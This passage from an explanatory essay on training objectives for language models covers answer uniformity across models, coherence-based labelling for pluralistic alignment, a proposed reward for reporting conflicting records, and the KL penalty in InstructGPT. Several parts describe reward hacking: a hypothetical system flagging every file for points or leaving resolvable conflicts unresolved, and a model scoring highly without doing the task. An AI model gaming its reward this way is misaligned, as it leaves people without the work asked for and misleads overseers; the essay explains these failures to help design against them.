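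There is evidence of such uniformity. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that language models often repeat themselves on open-ended requests, and that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were versions of "time is a river", and many of the rest described time as a weaver. Approval isn't the only possible explanation, because companies also train on overlapping text and sometimes on one another's outputs.

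A model that gives uniform answers may still contain information about other views. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to extract this information. For each group, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one US political party, ICM labelled a set of survey answers or other examples so that the labels fitted together. A chat model then read the labelled examples and predicted the group's other opinions. On questions from surveys in many countries, its predictions were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples had the group's real majority answers.

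They also made sets of labels that were equally accurate but less coherent. The model did about eight percentage points worse on the surveys with these labels. Random mistakes seem to make it harder for the model to infer what kind of group the labels describe, while ICM's mistakes are at least consistent with its other labels. This is good evidence that coherence can help a model generalise beyond the examples it sees, but coherent labels can also be wrong. The method brought no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or US political independents, and it made the predictions for Brazil worse.

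Here coherence within each group's views helps preserve the differences between groups. But integration also requires joining their views. A model that can answer as a Democrat and then as a Republican hasn't done that, and an answer that lists every reasonable view may leave the reader with the same conflict as before.

### An objective for holding contradictions

No one seems to have published a test of a training objective for the ability Fitzgerald described, to keep two opposed ideas in mind and still act well. Such a test could start with cases like Ms Hall's conflicting allergy records. The system would get one reward for reporting a conflict that the evidence can't settle, and another for choosing an action that is safe whichever record is right, such as prescribing a different antibiotic.

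Even this simple objective would be easy to exploit. Suppose 10 of 100 patient files contain a real conflict and the system earns a point for each one it reports. If false alarms carry no penalty, it can report all 100 files and earn all 10 points. A penalty of one point for each false alarm would reduce its score to −80, but too large a penalty would train it not to report doubtful cases. The system might also leave conflicts unresolved when a phone call to the pharmacy would settle them, because it earns nothing for resolving them. The developers would have to reward resolving a conflict where that is possible and reporting it as unresolved where it isn't, so they would need to know which conflicts can be resolved.

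Some existing experiments test parts of this ability, such as leaving a question open. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. An ideal method would have been confident about the maths and given the political claims scores in the middle. Every method that lacked correct labels for these tasks was about as confident about the political claims as about the maths.

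When ICM has finished, some labels still fit badly with the others. Mahbub and colleagues asked for human answers to the questions with those labels first, and the model then predicted the group's other views better than it did with the same number of human answers to arbitrary questions. The conflicts showed where human answers would help most, but the aim was still to remove them, which is closer to Popper's view of contradiction than to Fitzgerald's.

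### Combined objectives

| Intelligence as | Quantity to optimise | How training works | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Next-token log loss | Adjust the model to make the real next token more probable | It repeats common human mistakes |
| Control | Expected reward | Make high-scoring behaviour more likely | It finds a way to score highly without doing the task |
| Adaptation | Distance outside several safe ranges, or speed of learning | Penalise shortage and excess, or vary the tasks | It neglects whatever the ranges or tasks leave out |
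| Coherence | Mutual predictability with few conflicts | Search for labels that fit together, then train on them | It finds a coherent pattern that nobody wanted |
| Integration of difference | Endorsement by people who disagree | Draft statements and choose by predicted votes | It produces a bland statement or ignores outsiders |
| Holding contradictions | Perhaps correct reports of open conflicts, with safe action | Apparently untested | It might report everything or resolve nothing |

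Developers rarely use only one of these. The Habermas Machine began as a next-word predictor, and its makers then trained it on the rankings and ratings of people who disagreed. The assistant that learned from ICM's labels combined prediction, coherence and reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, learned from text, from example answers and then from human preferences. In its last stage the objective included a term of this kind:

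reward − β × log2(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability the model gave an answer before this stage, p_new is the probability it gives now, and β sets how much the change counts. If an answer with a reward of 5 has become 512 times as probable and β is 0.5, its score is 5 − 0.5 × 9, or 0.5. An ordinary answer with a reward of 3 and an unchanged probability still scores 3. The second term penalises the model for moving far from what it learned by imitating people, which discourages many kinds of reward hacking. If β is too large, though, the model also keeps the mistakes it learned from them.
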